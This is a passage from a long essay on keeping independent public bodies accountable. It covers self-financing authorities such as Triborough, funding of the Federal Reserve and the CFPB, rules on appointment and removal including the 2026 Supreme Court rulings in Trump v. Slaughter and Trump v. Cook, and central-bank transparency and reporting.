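Suppose that an authority has repaid the debt on its first bridge, which in the original theory is the moment to close. It has $60 million a year left after running costs. Lenders will accept 30-year bonds at 4 per cent, but they want the authority's income to be 1.4 times its yearly debt payments, a safety margin called coverage. The authority can therefore promise payments of 60 / 1.4 = $42.9 million a year. With equal yearly payments, each dollar of payment supports this much borrowing:

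(1 − 1.04⁻³⁰) / 0.04 = 17.29

The authority can raise 42.9 × 17.29, or about $741 million, and start building without any legislator or taxpayer voting on it. If it had to remit the $60 million every year, it could not build anything new until somebody voted to give it the money.

The authority can borrow more than the first $741 million, because the new crossing will charge tolls too. Suppose the crossing earns 5 per cent of its cost each year after upkeep, or $37 million. This is less than its own debt payments of $43 million, so nobody would have lent to it as a separate business. But lenders look at the income of the whole authority, and the extra $37 million supports another $458 million of bonds. If every later project does equally well, the original $60 million a year eventually supports about $1.9 billion of building, even though each new project loses money on its own. If projects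 earned more than about 8.1 per cent of their cost each year, the authority could keep borrowing and building for as long as it found such projects.

A remittance rule does not prevent this if it covers only what is left after debt payments. The authority can still borrow the $741 million, deduct the $43 million annual debt payments and remit the remaining $17 million. Lawmakers also have to control new borrowing, or take the surplus before payments on new debt. The Federal Reserve's remittance has a similar gap. The Fed creates deposits to buy bonds and deducts the interest on those deposits before it pays the Treasury, so the remittance keeps it from growing rich but does not stop it from taking large financial risks.

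New York State merged Triborough into the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) in 1968 and redirected Triborough's surplus to subways, buses and commuter railways. The crossings still pay for themselves, but their managers can no longer use the surplus to build more roads.

### Should legislators vote on the money every year?

Congress arranged for the Federal Reserve to fund the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau's director requests the amount he or she thinks it reasonably needs, originally up to 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. An association of payday lenders argued that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law, and in 2022 a federal appeals court agreed.

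In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for the bureau in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that allows spending from a named source for stated purposes. Early Congresses had let the customs service and the post office fund themselves from the fees they collected. The Constitution limits appropriations for the army to two years, which suggests that the framers did not expect every other appropriation to expire.

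Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Congress could now fund an agency forever without reviewing the money. He made an exception for the Federal Reserve as a "special arrangement sanctioned by history", a phrase the Supreme Court quoted with approval in Cook's case two years later. The 2024 ruling settled only the question of Congress's power, so whether such funding is wise remains open.

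The best argument for yearly votes on funding is that an agency that depends on them runs out of money if legislators do nothing, so it has to come back and explain itself. A self-financing agency keeps operating unless its critics can assemble a majority to stop it. Yearly votes also make legislators compare an agency's funding requests with those of schools or the army.

However, legislators can use a yearly budget vote to control decisions they have supposedly given away. Since 2015, Congress has used its spending laws to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from making companies disclose their political donations. A committee could similarly threaten a central bank's budget a few months before an election. American lawmakers faced this danger during the Revolutionary War, when, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in Cook's case, Congress printed so much money that the currency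 became almost worthless. Congress then turned to a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders.

Yearly budget votes also failed to control Hoover, because the subcommittee that could have cut his budget never wanted to. Such votes let legislators ask questions but don't give them a reason to. The extra opportunity is probably not worth the risk for a central bank, since anyone can check its results against published inflation figures. The case for yearly votes is much stronger when an agency has a vague goal and works in secret.

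An independent source of money also does not protect an agency from its own head. Russell Vought, whom Trump appointed acting director of the CFPB, decided in February 2025 that the bureau needed no more money for the time being. The Federal Reserve's accounts show that it paid the bureau $663 million in 2024 but only $245 million in 2025, all of it in the first three months. In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent. In November the Justice Department argued that the bureau was entitled only to a share of the Federal Reserve's earnings, and that a central bank making losses had none. A federal judge rejected this in December, and payments resumed in 2026.

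New Zealand has tried a compromise in which the finance minister and the central bank agree on five-year spending limits. In 2025 the government cut the bank's operating budget by about a quarter, and the governor, Adrian Orr, resigned during the funding dispute. The bank kept control of interest rates. Ministers said its spending had grown too fast. That is a fair concern for elected politicians, but it would be hard to prove that displeasure with the bank's policies played no part in the cut. A five-year agreement at least gives a minister fewer chances to apply such pressure than a yearly budget does.

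### New York's reform acts

New York has tightened oversight of its public authorities without going back to yearly votes. Its Public Authorities Accountability Act of 2005 required them to publish audited accounts, budgets and details of their debts, to train board members and to follow rules when they sell property. The Public Authorities Reform Act of 2009 went further by requiring board members to acknowledge a legal duty to the authority and its mission, which is meant to stop them from simply obeying whoever appointed them. An independent Authorities Budget Office can demand documents and publicly censure an authority. The state comptroller can review contracts worth more than $1 million in advance if the authority awarded them without competition or is paying with state money. The act also restricted authorities' freedom to create subsidiaries.

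Both acts control spending much more than borrowing, and neither sets a general ceiling on authority debt. New York's other limits cover only some authorities and projects. After its Urban Development Corporation defaulted in 1975, the state created a board that must approve new projects by certain authorities. A different board must approve the MTA's investment plan for subways and railways, and any one voting member can block it. The MTA's bridges and tunnels, which Moses once controlled, are exempt from this review.

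There is little evidence of the acts' effect. The public can learn far more about an authority's finances than it could in Moses's time, but the MTA's debt grew from roughly $30 billion in 2010 to more than $40 billion by the early 2020s. That growth does not prove the acts failed, since governors and legislators wanted the investment and the acts did not forbid it. The Authorities Budget Office has about a dozen staff to monitor nearly 600 authorities, and it cannot fine anyone or dismiss a board member.

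Officials can also move spending outside the rules. In the 2010s New York paid for factories in Buffalo through a nonprofit corporation linked to the state university, and the comptroller did not review its contracts in advance. A limit that covers only bodies called "authorities" gives politicians a reason to use another kind of body.

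## Appointment, terms of office and removal

Control over an agency's money helps little if nobody can replace the person who spends it. But if politicians can replace that person whenever they like, the agency isn't really independent. Rules on appointment and removal therefore have to prevent a government from filling every seat with its own supporters and one official from staying for decades. The usual remedies conflict, because long terms protect officials from the government of the day but also give them time to make themselves indispensable.

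### Seven governors and twelve votes

The president nominates the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the Senate confirms them. A full term lasts 14 years, and a governor who has served one cannot be reappointed. If a governor leaves early, the successor serves only the rest of that term. Lisa Cook joined in 2022 for the last two years of Janet Yellen's unfinished term. President Biden then gave her a full term, which runs until 2038. An early departure therefore gives a president an extra seat to fill but does not change when that seat's term ends.

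The president nominates one governor to chair the board for four years, and the Senate confirms the choice in a separate vote. The chair's term does not match the president's. When Trump began his second term in January 2025, Jerome Powell's term as chair ran until May 2026, and Kevin Warsh's lasts until May 2030, more than a year into the next presidency. Presidents can renominate a chair, and both William McChesney Martin and Alan Greenspan held the job for more than 18 years. The prospect of another term also gives a chair a reason to please the president. The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board each serve a single eight-year term, which removes this incentive.

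The governors hold only seven of the twelve votes on monetary policy. The president of the New York regional bank has a permanent vote, and the other eleven regional presidents take turns with the remaining four. The directors of each regional bank choose its president for a five-year term, subject to the governors' approval. Appointments were also divided at the Second Bank of the United States, founded in 1816. The Supreme Court noted in its opinion in Cook's case that the president appointed only five of that bank's 25 directors and private shareholders chose the rest.

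### How long a majority takes

If a board has n seats and terms of T years that end at even intervals, a seat falls vacant every T/n years. The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats and 14-year terms, so a seat falls vacant every two years. A president may get the first vacancy at once or wait almost two years for it, so filling m seats takes between 2(m − 1) and 2m years. Appointing four of the seven governors, a majority, therefore takes six to eight years.

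Federal Reserve governors' terms end on 31 January of even-numbered years, and US presidents take office on 20 January of odd-numbered years. The first vacancy therefore comes about a year into a presidency and the fourth about seven years into it. A president fills two seats in one term and, if re-elected, will have appointed a majority about a year before leaving office.

| Board | Seats falling due in four years | Time to fill a majority |
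|---|---|---|
| Seven members, 14-year terms (Federal Reserve) | 2 | 6 to 8 years |
| Seven members, 7-year terms | 4 | 3 to 4 years |
| Five members, 7-year terms (Federal Trade Commission) | About 3 | About 3 to 4 years |

Staggered 14-year terms protect the Federal Reserve Board's independence only if enough governors are willing to stay, and few stay for the full term. In practice, presidents therefore choose a majority of the board sooner than the schedule implies. Biden appointed four new governors between May 2022 and September 2023, so he had chosen a majority within three years of taking office.

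A US president needs seven of the twelve votes on the committee that sets monetary policy, so four governors are not enough. Filling all seven governors' seats on schedule would take about 13 years. But a majority of governors can also approve or reject the appointment of regional presidents. The 1913 law also gave the board the power to suspend or remove the regional banks' officers, as Justice Clarence Thomas notes in his dissent in Cook's case. A US president with four loyal governors could therefore put pressure on the regional presidents who cast the other votes. In December 2025 the governors unanimously approved new five-year terms for eleven regional presidents (the twelfth was retiring), which makes such pressure harder until 2031.

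A president who could dismiss governors at will could gain a majority immediately. If three of the seven governors supported him and four did not, he could dismiss two of the four and leave his supporters with a three-to-two majority. The Senate could not prevent this by refusing to confirm replacements, because he would not need any. The other governors might even support him without any dismissals, since they would know that he could remove them.

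### The states' nominees in Germany

West Germany relied on divided nominations as well as long terms. Under the Bundesbank Act of 1957, a central bank council decided monetary policy. The federal government nominated at most ten of its members: the bank's president, vice-president and up to eight other directors. The Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit, nominated the other eleven, who were the presidents of the regional central banks. No federal government could therefore nominate a majority, however long it stayed in power. Members normally served for eight years, twice as long as a parliament, and could be reappointed.

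Reunification increased the number of states to 16. To keep the council from growing too large, a 1992 reform cut the number of regional banks to nine, some of them covering several states, and the number of directors to at most eight. The states still had nine of up to 17 seats.

A 2002 reform abolished the council and created a single executive board of eight. The federal government nominated four members, including the president and vice-president. The Bundesrat nominated the other four, but now needed the federal government's agreement. A later change cut the board to six, with three nominations each. The states lost their majority and their free choice of members, but this mattered less because the Bundesbank no longer set interest rates. Since 1999 its president has had one vote among many on the European Central Bank's governing council.

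Dividing nominations between two levels of government does not keep political parties out, because the same parties run both. The economist Roland Vaubel argued in the 1990s that the old council tended to loosen policy before an election if the governing parties' nominees had a majority, and to tighten it if they did not. Other economists disputed his statistics, and a council member's party is a poor guide to how he will vote. Still, his argument is a reasonable warning that having many appointers does not guarantee many independent points of view.

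The Bundesbank Act contains no detailed procedure for dismissing a board member. In September 2010 the board itself asked Germany's federal president to remove one of its members, Thilo Sarrazin, after he published a book with inflammatory claims about Muslim immigrants. Sarrazin agreed to leave before the president decided. It probably mattered that the request came from his colleagues, since a government that wanted to change interest rates could not have started the process on its own.

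### Ten years for the FBI's director

Hoover had neither a fixed term nor protection from dismissal. An attorney general appointed him in 1924 without a Senate vote, and eight presidents kept him for 48 years. He was due to retire at 70, but Lyndon Johnson exempted him in 1964. Governors similarly extended Moses's state posts after he passed the normal retirement age. A limit on tenure does little if the politicians who rely on an official can waive it.

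In 1968 Congress required the Senate to confirm Hoover's successors as FBI director. L. Patrick Gray, the acting director, disclosed at his confirmation hearings in 1973 that he had given files from the Watergate burglary investigation to the White House, and his nomination failed. In 1976 Congress limited directors to a single ten-year term. It wanted directors who would not depend on one president, but it also wanted to keep them from becoming as entrenched as Hoover had been.

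The law did much more for the second aim. Presidents can still dismiss a director at any time, as Bill Clinton did in 1993 and Trump did in 2017. Christopher Wray left in January 2025 with more than two years of his term remaining, after Trump had announced a replacement. Only Robert Mueller has served ten years, and Congress had to pass a special law in 2011 to let him stay for another two. The Supreme Court said in a footnote to Cook's case that, without protection from removal, the date on which a term expires is "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor".

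Moses's terms at Triborough looked more like those of a Federal Reserve governor. The board had three members with staggered six-year terms, so a seat fell vacant every two years, and a mayor needed two to four years to fill a majority. Every mayor who served a full term could have replaced or outnumbered Moses, but they reappointed him because they thought they needed him. A ban on second terms would have removed him from the board by the early 1940s.

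He might still have run it from outside, because his many other posts gave him more ways to control the city's roads. A term limit therefore needs a rule against holding several offices at once. American law requires Federal Reserve governors to devote their entire time to the job. When Stephen Miran joined the board in September 2025, he took unpaid leave from his post as a White House economic adviser instead of resigning. A year earlier, he and Katz had proposed a four-year ban on moves between the executive branch and the Federal Reserve.

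The proposal also shows how one appointment rule can substitute for another. The national board's governors would serve for eight years and be removable at will, but the governors of the fifty states would control the regional banks, which would have more say over monetary policy. This is similar to the old German council, except that the national government could dismiss its own appointees. The arrangement could work if the regional votes were really independent, but it would fail if the national board kept its power to remove regional officials.

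### The campaign for a majority

Trump began his second term with two governors he had appointed in his first, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller. He had also made Powell chair, but now wanted him gone because Powell would not cut interest rates quickly. In August 2025 another governor, Adriana Kugler, resigned months before her term ended, and Trump gave her seat to Miran. With one more seat, he would have appointed four of the seven governors.

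On 20 August William Pulte, who headed the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. Less than half an hour later, Trump demanded on social media that she resign. The allegation concerns two loans she took out in 2021, before she joined the board. She borrowed $203,000 for a house in Michigan and, two weeks later, $540,000 for a property in Georgia. Each agreement described the property as her principal residence, for which lenders often charge less. Cook's lawyers say that she made an inadvertent error and that other documents described the Georgia property as a holiday home. Nobody has charged her with a crime.

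Trump dismissed Cook by letter on 25 August and told his cabinet the next day that he would soon have a majority. She sued. On 9 September a district judge ordered the Federal Reserve to let her stay while the case continued, and on 15 September an appeals court refused to suspend that order. She voted at the interest-rate meeting that began the following day.

Powell faced a different kind of pressure. In January 2026 he announced that the Justice Department had served the Federal Reserve with subpoenas and was threatening to prosecute him over his June 2025 testimony to a Senate committee about the renovation of the bank's headquarters. He called the testimony a pretext and said he was being threatened because the bank had refused to set interest rates as the president wished. The inquiry was dangerous because a president who cannot dismiss an official under the rules on removal may still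 have prosecutors who can make the job unbearable.

The Senate's role in appointments was a useful defence. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the banking committee, said he would oppose any nominee to the Federal Reserve until the Justice Department resolved its investigation. The Republican majority on the committee was so small that his vote could block Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell. The Justice Department dropped the investigation in April, according to Financial Express' *Trump sets up committee to investigate Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The Senate confirmed Warsh in May.

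Appointing the chair has not given Trump the interest rates he wants. *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook*, an article on the German investor site aktiencheck, reports that the Federal Reserve raised its rate in September and left it unchanged in October by ten votes to two. Both dissenters, Cook and Beth Hammack of the Cleveland regional bank, wanted another increase. This is some evidence that long terms and a large committee limit a president's influence over rates, though inflation may have left any competent committee little choice.

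### Two rulings on one day

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. In one, Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. The FTC enforces competition and consumer law. The law governing the FTC allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump cited none of these grounds. He told the two members that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

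In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion starts from the Constitution's first words on the executive, which place all executive power in one president. Roberts reasons that the president needs subordinates because he cannot carry out every law alone, and that he can be responsible for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts writes that the First Congress accepted this in 1789, after James Madison had argued for a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officer to the president and from the president to the people. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and Roberts concludes that its members must be removable at will because these are all executive powers.

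The court reached this result by overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same commission. That decision had described the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts said later rulings had already undermined this description. Slaughter proposed that courts accept any reasonable limit on removal. Roberts rejected this because it would let Congress take most of the executive branch out of the president's control.

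Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the ABA Journal, she called the majority's view "a half-baked theory of executive power" that depends on undefined exceptions. She warned that the ruling would disrupt many agencies that Congress had designed to base decisions on expertise, most of them run by bipartisan commissions.

In the second case, *Trump v. Cook*, Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three dissenters from the FTC case to form a majority of five. The government had made three main arguments, and the Supreme Court rejected them all:

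- **No court may review the president's reasons.** Roberts answered that Congress had allowed removal only "for cause" and that courts decide what a law means.
- **Almost any concern about an official's conduct or competence is a cause.** The majority required a "substantial threshold". How high it is depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The main question is whether the official is unfit or the president merely wants someone more agreeable.
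- **A court cannot keep a governor in office while the case continues.** If this were right, Roberts wrote, a president could remove a governor for years without a good reason.

The majority also rejected Cook's definition of cause. She had argued that only poor performance in office or ineligibility could count, so nothing she did before 2022 could justify her removal. The court decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had not given her a proper chance to respond. She was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline, but a social media post telling her to resign provided none of these.

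Four justices dissented. Thomas thought any cause was enough to remove a governor, that the law required no hearing, and that protecting governors from dismissal was unconstitutional anyway. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch objected that the majority had settled difficult questions before the lower courts had established the facts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the court should not have discussed the constitutional question, which the government had not raised. She also saw "serious tension" with the FTC ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

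The majority justified the exception for the Federal Reserve by comparing it with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of presidential control. But those banks did not regulate other banks or impose penalties, as the Federal Reserve's board does, an objection Thomas makes at length. The law professor Lev Menand also questions the comparison in Consumer Finance Monitor's *The Supreme Court Opinions in Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook*, pointing out that a bank differs from an agency that regulates banks. In a separate opinion, Kavanaugh gave the more practical reason that the court had to decide the Federal Reserve's status because doubt about it after the FTC ruling could have caused economic turmoil.

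### What the rulings left open

The court did not decide whether Cook did anything wrong or whether the allegations, if true, would be sufficient cause. It left open how far Congress could extend the Federal Reserve's protected powers, and a footnote suggests that powers only distantly related to monetary policy might not qualify, which could eventually affect bank supervision. The FTC ruling also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Neither ruling settled whether a president may demote the chair to an ordinary governor. The Federal Reserve Act requires cause to remove a governor but has no rule on removing the chair from that post.

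The Supreme Court has since declined to review an appeals court ruling that allowed Trump to dismiss Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* reports. Members of most other commissions now have little reason to expect courts to protect them from dismissal.

Trump tried again to remove Cook, which the majority had said he could do if he gave her notice and a chance to reply. In August 2026 the White House wrote to her that he was considering removing her, and on 9 October he set up a "committee of inquiry". President William Howard Taft had convened a committee of the same name before he dismissed two customs officials, and Roberts cited it in his opinion as an example of more procedure than the law requires.

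Three Trump officials sit on the committee: Kevin Hassett (his chief economic adviser), Andrea Lucas (chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission) and Keith Sonderling (acting head of the government ethics office). They will establish the facts and recommend whether there is cause. The hearing will be closed, though Rugaber (2026), in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, reports that the White House will publish a transcript. In early November, Cook and the Justice Department jointly asked the district judge to pause her lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026).

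Cook has refused to attend on these terms. Her lawyer has objected to the fairness of the process, according to CBS News, because Hassett had already commented on her case in public and the White House had not explained what it thought "cause" meant. The lawyer also objected that Cook would have to hand over her documents at once but would see the White House's evidence only a week before the hearing. Officials had already warned in a letter of 3 November that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" from her absence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee has postponed the hearing from 5 November to 14 December.

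A president who has complained about an official's votes should not choose who judges her mortgage applications. The UnPopulist's *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture a Case* recalls that Trump has called Cook "an automatic no vote" on lower interest rates. There is still a plausible case that Cook should attend. She says the facts clear her, a transcript would let the public judge, and her refusal makes it easier for the White House to claim that it gave her a fair chance.

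The right to a hearing has so far delayed Cook's removal, and she was still voting fifteen months after Trump first dismissed her. Whether it can also prevent her removal depends on how closely the courts examine the president's reasons after the hearing. The investment bank TD Cowen, cited in the aktiencheck article, puts Trump's chance of removing her at about 25 per cent.

Europe has a stronger version of the same protection. A government may dismiss the governor of a euro-area national central bank only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job, and the governor can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption authority arrested the country's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, and barred him from his duties. The Court of Justice annulled the ban the following year because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. Latvian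 officials had no influence over that decision. A Latvian court later convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery, which illustrates that a rule meant to protect governors from false charges will sometimes keep a dishonest one in office for longer.

### Are only removable officials accountable?

The FTC ruling rests on the text of the Constitution and on a claim about accountability. Voters who dislike what the FTC does cannot vote against its members. They can vote against the president, but that is fair only if the president could have stopped the members. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning in the *Federalist Papers* that sharing executive power among several people tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He adds that agencies free of the president's control often obey members of Congress instead. Thomas applies the same reasoning to central banking and accuses the majority in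 Cook's case of defending executive power without accountability.

This is a serious argument about a real weakness of for-cause protection. A Federal Reserve governor who is honest and hard-working but badly wrong about inflation can stay until the term ends. Congress can question the governor, but the consequences are slight by Bovens's standard. Voters harmed by the mistake may find this hard to accept.

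Hoover could be removed, but that did not make him accountable, because none of his superiors knew enough about what he was doing, or wanted to know. A power of dismissal produces accountability only if the person who has it can find out what the official has done and is willing to act. An official who serves at the president's pleasure answers to one person, whose wishes may conflict with the law. The president can dismiss the official for breaking the law, but also for refusing to break it or for doing what Congress ordered.

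Roberts concedes part of this in his opinion in Cook's case. He wrote that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would think about that risk when deciding how to vote, and that nothing could do more damage to the independence Congress wanted. The same is true of a commissioner deciding whether to investigate a company owned by the president's friends. The difference between the two cases is therefore mainly constitutional and historical, and it gives other countries, whose constitutions divide executive power differently, little reason to make every official removable at will.

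New Zealand's 1989 central bank law tied dismissal to performance. Ministers could have the governor removed for missing the agreed inflation target, but not for meeting it by means they disliked. Inflation went slightly above the target range in the mid-1990s and the governor, Don Brash, kept his job, so the threat was perhaps weaker than it looked. But he had to explain the miss to people who could have had him removed for it. Such a rule needs a target that outsiders can measure, which Hoover and Moses never had.

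## Reporting, audit and outside scrutiny

An overseer needs at least some information that the body it oversees neither writes nor selects. Don Brash could not hide that he had missed his inflation target, because New Zealand's statistics office, which his bank did not control, published the inflation rate. Hoover's superiors, by contrast, got nearly all their information about the FBI from the FBI itself, so an attorney general could have read every report Hoover sent him and learned only what Hoover wanted him to know.

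### Inspections and complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of getting such information, which they called police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. A fire alarm takes them less effort, because they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and then wait for someone to object.

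McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer to respond to alarms raised by constituents rather than patrol agencies themselves. Patrols waste time on agencies that nobody is unhappy with, while legislators get credit for dealing with a constituent's grievance. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that the bureaucracy is in fact highly accountable to Congress, according to Magazinnik's lecture for MIT students, *The Bureaucracy*.

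This seems too optimistic as a general rule. An alarm works only if the people harmed know about the harm and who caused it. The FBI sent anonymous letters to break up activists' marriages, and a husband who received one had no reason to complain to Congress about the FBI. Legislators also have to judge whether a complaint is true. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argue in *Learning from Oversight* that whether delegation amounts to abdication depends on what legislators can learn from oversight.

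Outside scrutiny worked well at the Federal Reserve in 2021. That September, a Wall Street Journal reporter used financial disclosure forms to show that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas regional bank, had made large share trades during the pandemic. Within three weeks, Kaplan and Eric Rosengren of the Boston bank, whose trades had also drawn criticism, announced they were leaving. No inspector had raised the matter, but the reporter depended on a rule requiring officials to file the forms.

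Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But she also describes oversight as partly symbolic, so its frequency does not show how much legislators learned. When several overseers share the work, each has a reason to leave it to the others.

### What central banks have to report

Under a 1978 law, the chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to House and Senate committees twice a year and submits a written report on monetary policy. The Bank of England's rate-setters appear before a House of Commons committee several times a year. The president of the European Central Bank (ECB) answers questions from a European Parliament committee every quarter, and the ECB also publishes an annual report for the Parliament and the member governments.

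| What the bank publishes | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by name | Same day | Same day | Never |
| Summary of the discussion | After three weeks | Same day | After four weeks, without names |
| Verbatim transcripts | After five years | After eight years, in part | None |

Of the three banks, only the Bank of England must write an open letter when inflation moves too far from its target. The governor must explain the miss, what the bank is doing about it and how long that will take. Mervyn King wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1 per cent. The governor faces no penalty, and the letters became routine in 2022, when inflation passed 11 per cent. They are useful because they commit the governor to an explanation and a forecast, which legislators can compare with events a year later.

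The bank also set up an Independent Evaluation Office in 2014. The office's staff work for the bank but report to the outside members of its board rather than to the officials whose work they assess. After the inflation of 2022, the board asked Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, to review the bank's forecasting with the office's help. He reported in 2024 that important software was out of date, which legislators with a few minutes each for questions would probably not have discovered.

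Hearings can frustrate legislators. In June 2011 George Mudie, a senior Labour member of the Commons committee, complained to King that he and his colleagues could only ask simple questions and listen to "very erudite explanations". Tucker, who was at the hearing, recalls the bank replying that monthly decisions were for the bank, but that parliament could change or abolish the arrangement. This is a fair answer in Britain or the United States, but it does not work for the European Parliament, which cannot rewrite the treaty that governs the ECB.

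### Can a central bank be accountable behind closed doors?

When the ECB took charge of the euro in 1999, it published neither votes nor minutes. Buiter (1999), in *Alice in Euroland*, argued that the bank could eventually lose its independence as a result. He was then a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, which published its votes and minutes. His main opponent was Otmar Issing, the ECB's chief economist, who had come from the Bundesbank.

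Issing (1999) argued in *The monetary policy of the ECB* that results mattered most in judging the bank. The ECB had announced that it would keep inflation below 2 per cent, and a separate statistical office published the figures, so any observer could see over time whether the bank was doing its job. Its president also explained its decisions to journalists every month and had to account to the European Parliament for any failure. Issing thought that publishing votes would do harm, because most members of the ECB's council were governors of national central banks. If the French government could see how the French governor voted, for example, it could put pressure on him.

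Buiter compared this attitude with that of a father who thinks that as long as he "brings home the bacon", his family should not ask where he got it. He also objected that the ECB had a record of just over two months and would need years, possibly decades, to build one that people could judge. Issing conceded part of this when he said that current prices might not fully reflect the ECB's actions, since monetary policy takes time to work. If so, good inflation figures in 1999 were weak evidence about the people then running the bank.

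Buiter's best argument against keeping votes secret was that they would leak. Seventeen council members and many staff would know the votes, so he expected every head of government to learn who had voted for what within five minutes. He noted that the Belgian governor had already leaked voting records in February. Secrecy would let governments keep pressing their governors without parliaments finding out, so a governor who gave in would never have to defend it.

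Both men had the Bundesbank in mind. Its council met in private, and its officials held that closed procedures did not matter as long as its actions were clear. This worked in Germany because the public had decades of evidence that the bank kept inflation low, and politicians who attacked it tended to lose, as Waigel did over the gold in 1997. But public opinion protected the Bundesbank much more than it controlled it, because voters could punish a minister for bullying the bank but could not punish its council. The ECB could not count on even that protection because it had not yet earned the public's trust.

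In an earlier VoxEU column, the economist Anne Sibert complained that the ECB's council never actually voted on interest rates, although the treaty has 834 words on the voting procedure. The ECB has since moved part of the way towards Buiter's position. It has published an account of each monetary policy meeting since 2015, but it still withholds names and votes. Another VoxEU column proposed that it publish how many members were on each side without identifying them. That would show whether a decision was close and would give national governments little new information to use.

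Leaks have continued, as Buiter expected. When the ECB decided to resume its bond purchases in September 2019, newspapers soon reported which governors had objected, and the Dutch governor publicly criticised the decision. Hiding names achieves little when so many people know them. Issing's worry about national pressure is better founded, given how governors get their jobs. SAFE Finance Blog's *Should votes in the ECB Governing Council be disclosed* points out that most of the people who set euro-area interest rates owe their posts to national authorities and are not accountable to any European body. Publishing their votes would mainly help national governments, which are not supposed to influence them.

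Buiter opposed publishing verbatim transcripts quickly, because members would come with prepared statements and hold the real discussion elsewhere. He thought this had already happened at the Federal Reserve, even with its five-year delay.

### The transcripts nobody knew about

Since the 1970s, Federal Reserve staff had taped the meetings of the committee that sets interest rates, to help them write the minutes. Committee members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congressman Henry Gonzalez, most members learned that typed transcripts were in the archives. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". But the Federal Reserve soon agreed to release the old transcripts once they were five years old, and members assumed it would release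 future ones too.

The change is a useful natural experiment because it surprised the members and had nothing to do with how their meetings were going. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares what members said before and after the change, using transcripts of 149 meetings from Greenspan's time as chairman, about 5.5 million words.

Counting words and interruptions was easy. To measure what members talked about, Hansen and colleagues used a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation. It treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached, and each statement as a mixture of topics:

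probability of a word in a statement = sum over topics of (topic's share of the statement × word's probability in that topic)

Suppose a statement is 70 per cent about prices and 30 per cent about jobs, and "wage" makes up 1 per cent of the words in the prices topic and 4 per cent in the jobs topic. Under the model, "wage" should then make up 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 per cent of the statement. The computer works backwards, estimating the topics and their shares from the words members used.

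Comparing only the years before and after 1993 could mislead because the economy changed too, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more to gain from looking clever and more to lose from looking foolish, because outsiders have not yet formed opinions of them. If newcomers' use of numbers rose by 5 units after 1993 and veterans' rose by 2, the researchers would attribute the extra 3 to publicity.

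The results differed between two parts of the meeting. In the first, members present views of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. After 1993, newcomers used more numbers in this part and covered more topics. In the second, members respond to the chairman's view of what to do about interest rates. In this part, newcomers spoke less often after 1993, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publicity apparently made them prepare more but also more reluctant to disagree.

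Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects using an influence score similar to the one Google first used to rank web pages. A member scores highly if colleagues go on to discuss the topics he raised, and even higher if those colleagues are influential themselves. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. Hansen and colleagues infer that the benefit from better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

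However, the score measures whose topics the committee took up, not whether it set better interest rates. Members could also have moved their disagreements into private conversations. Greenspan used to visit the other governors in their offices before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But the results were stronger when Hansen and colleagues looked only at the regional presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk this way.

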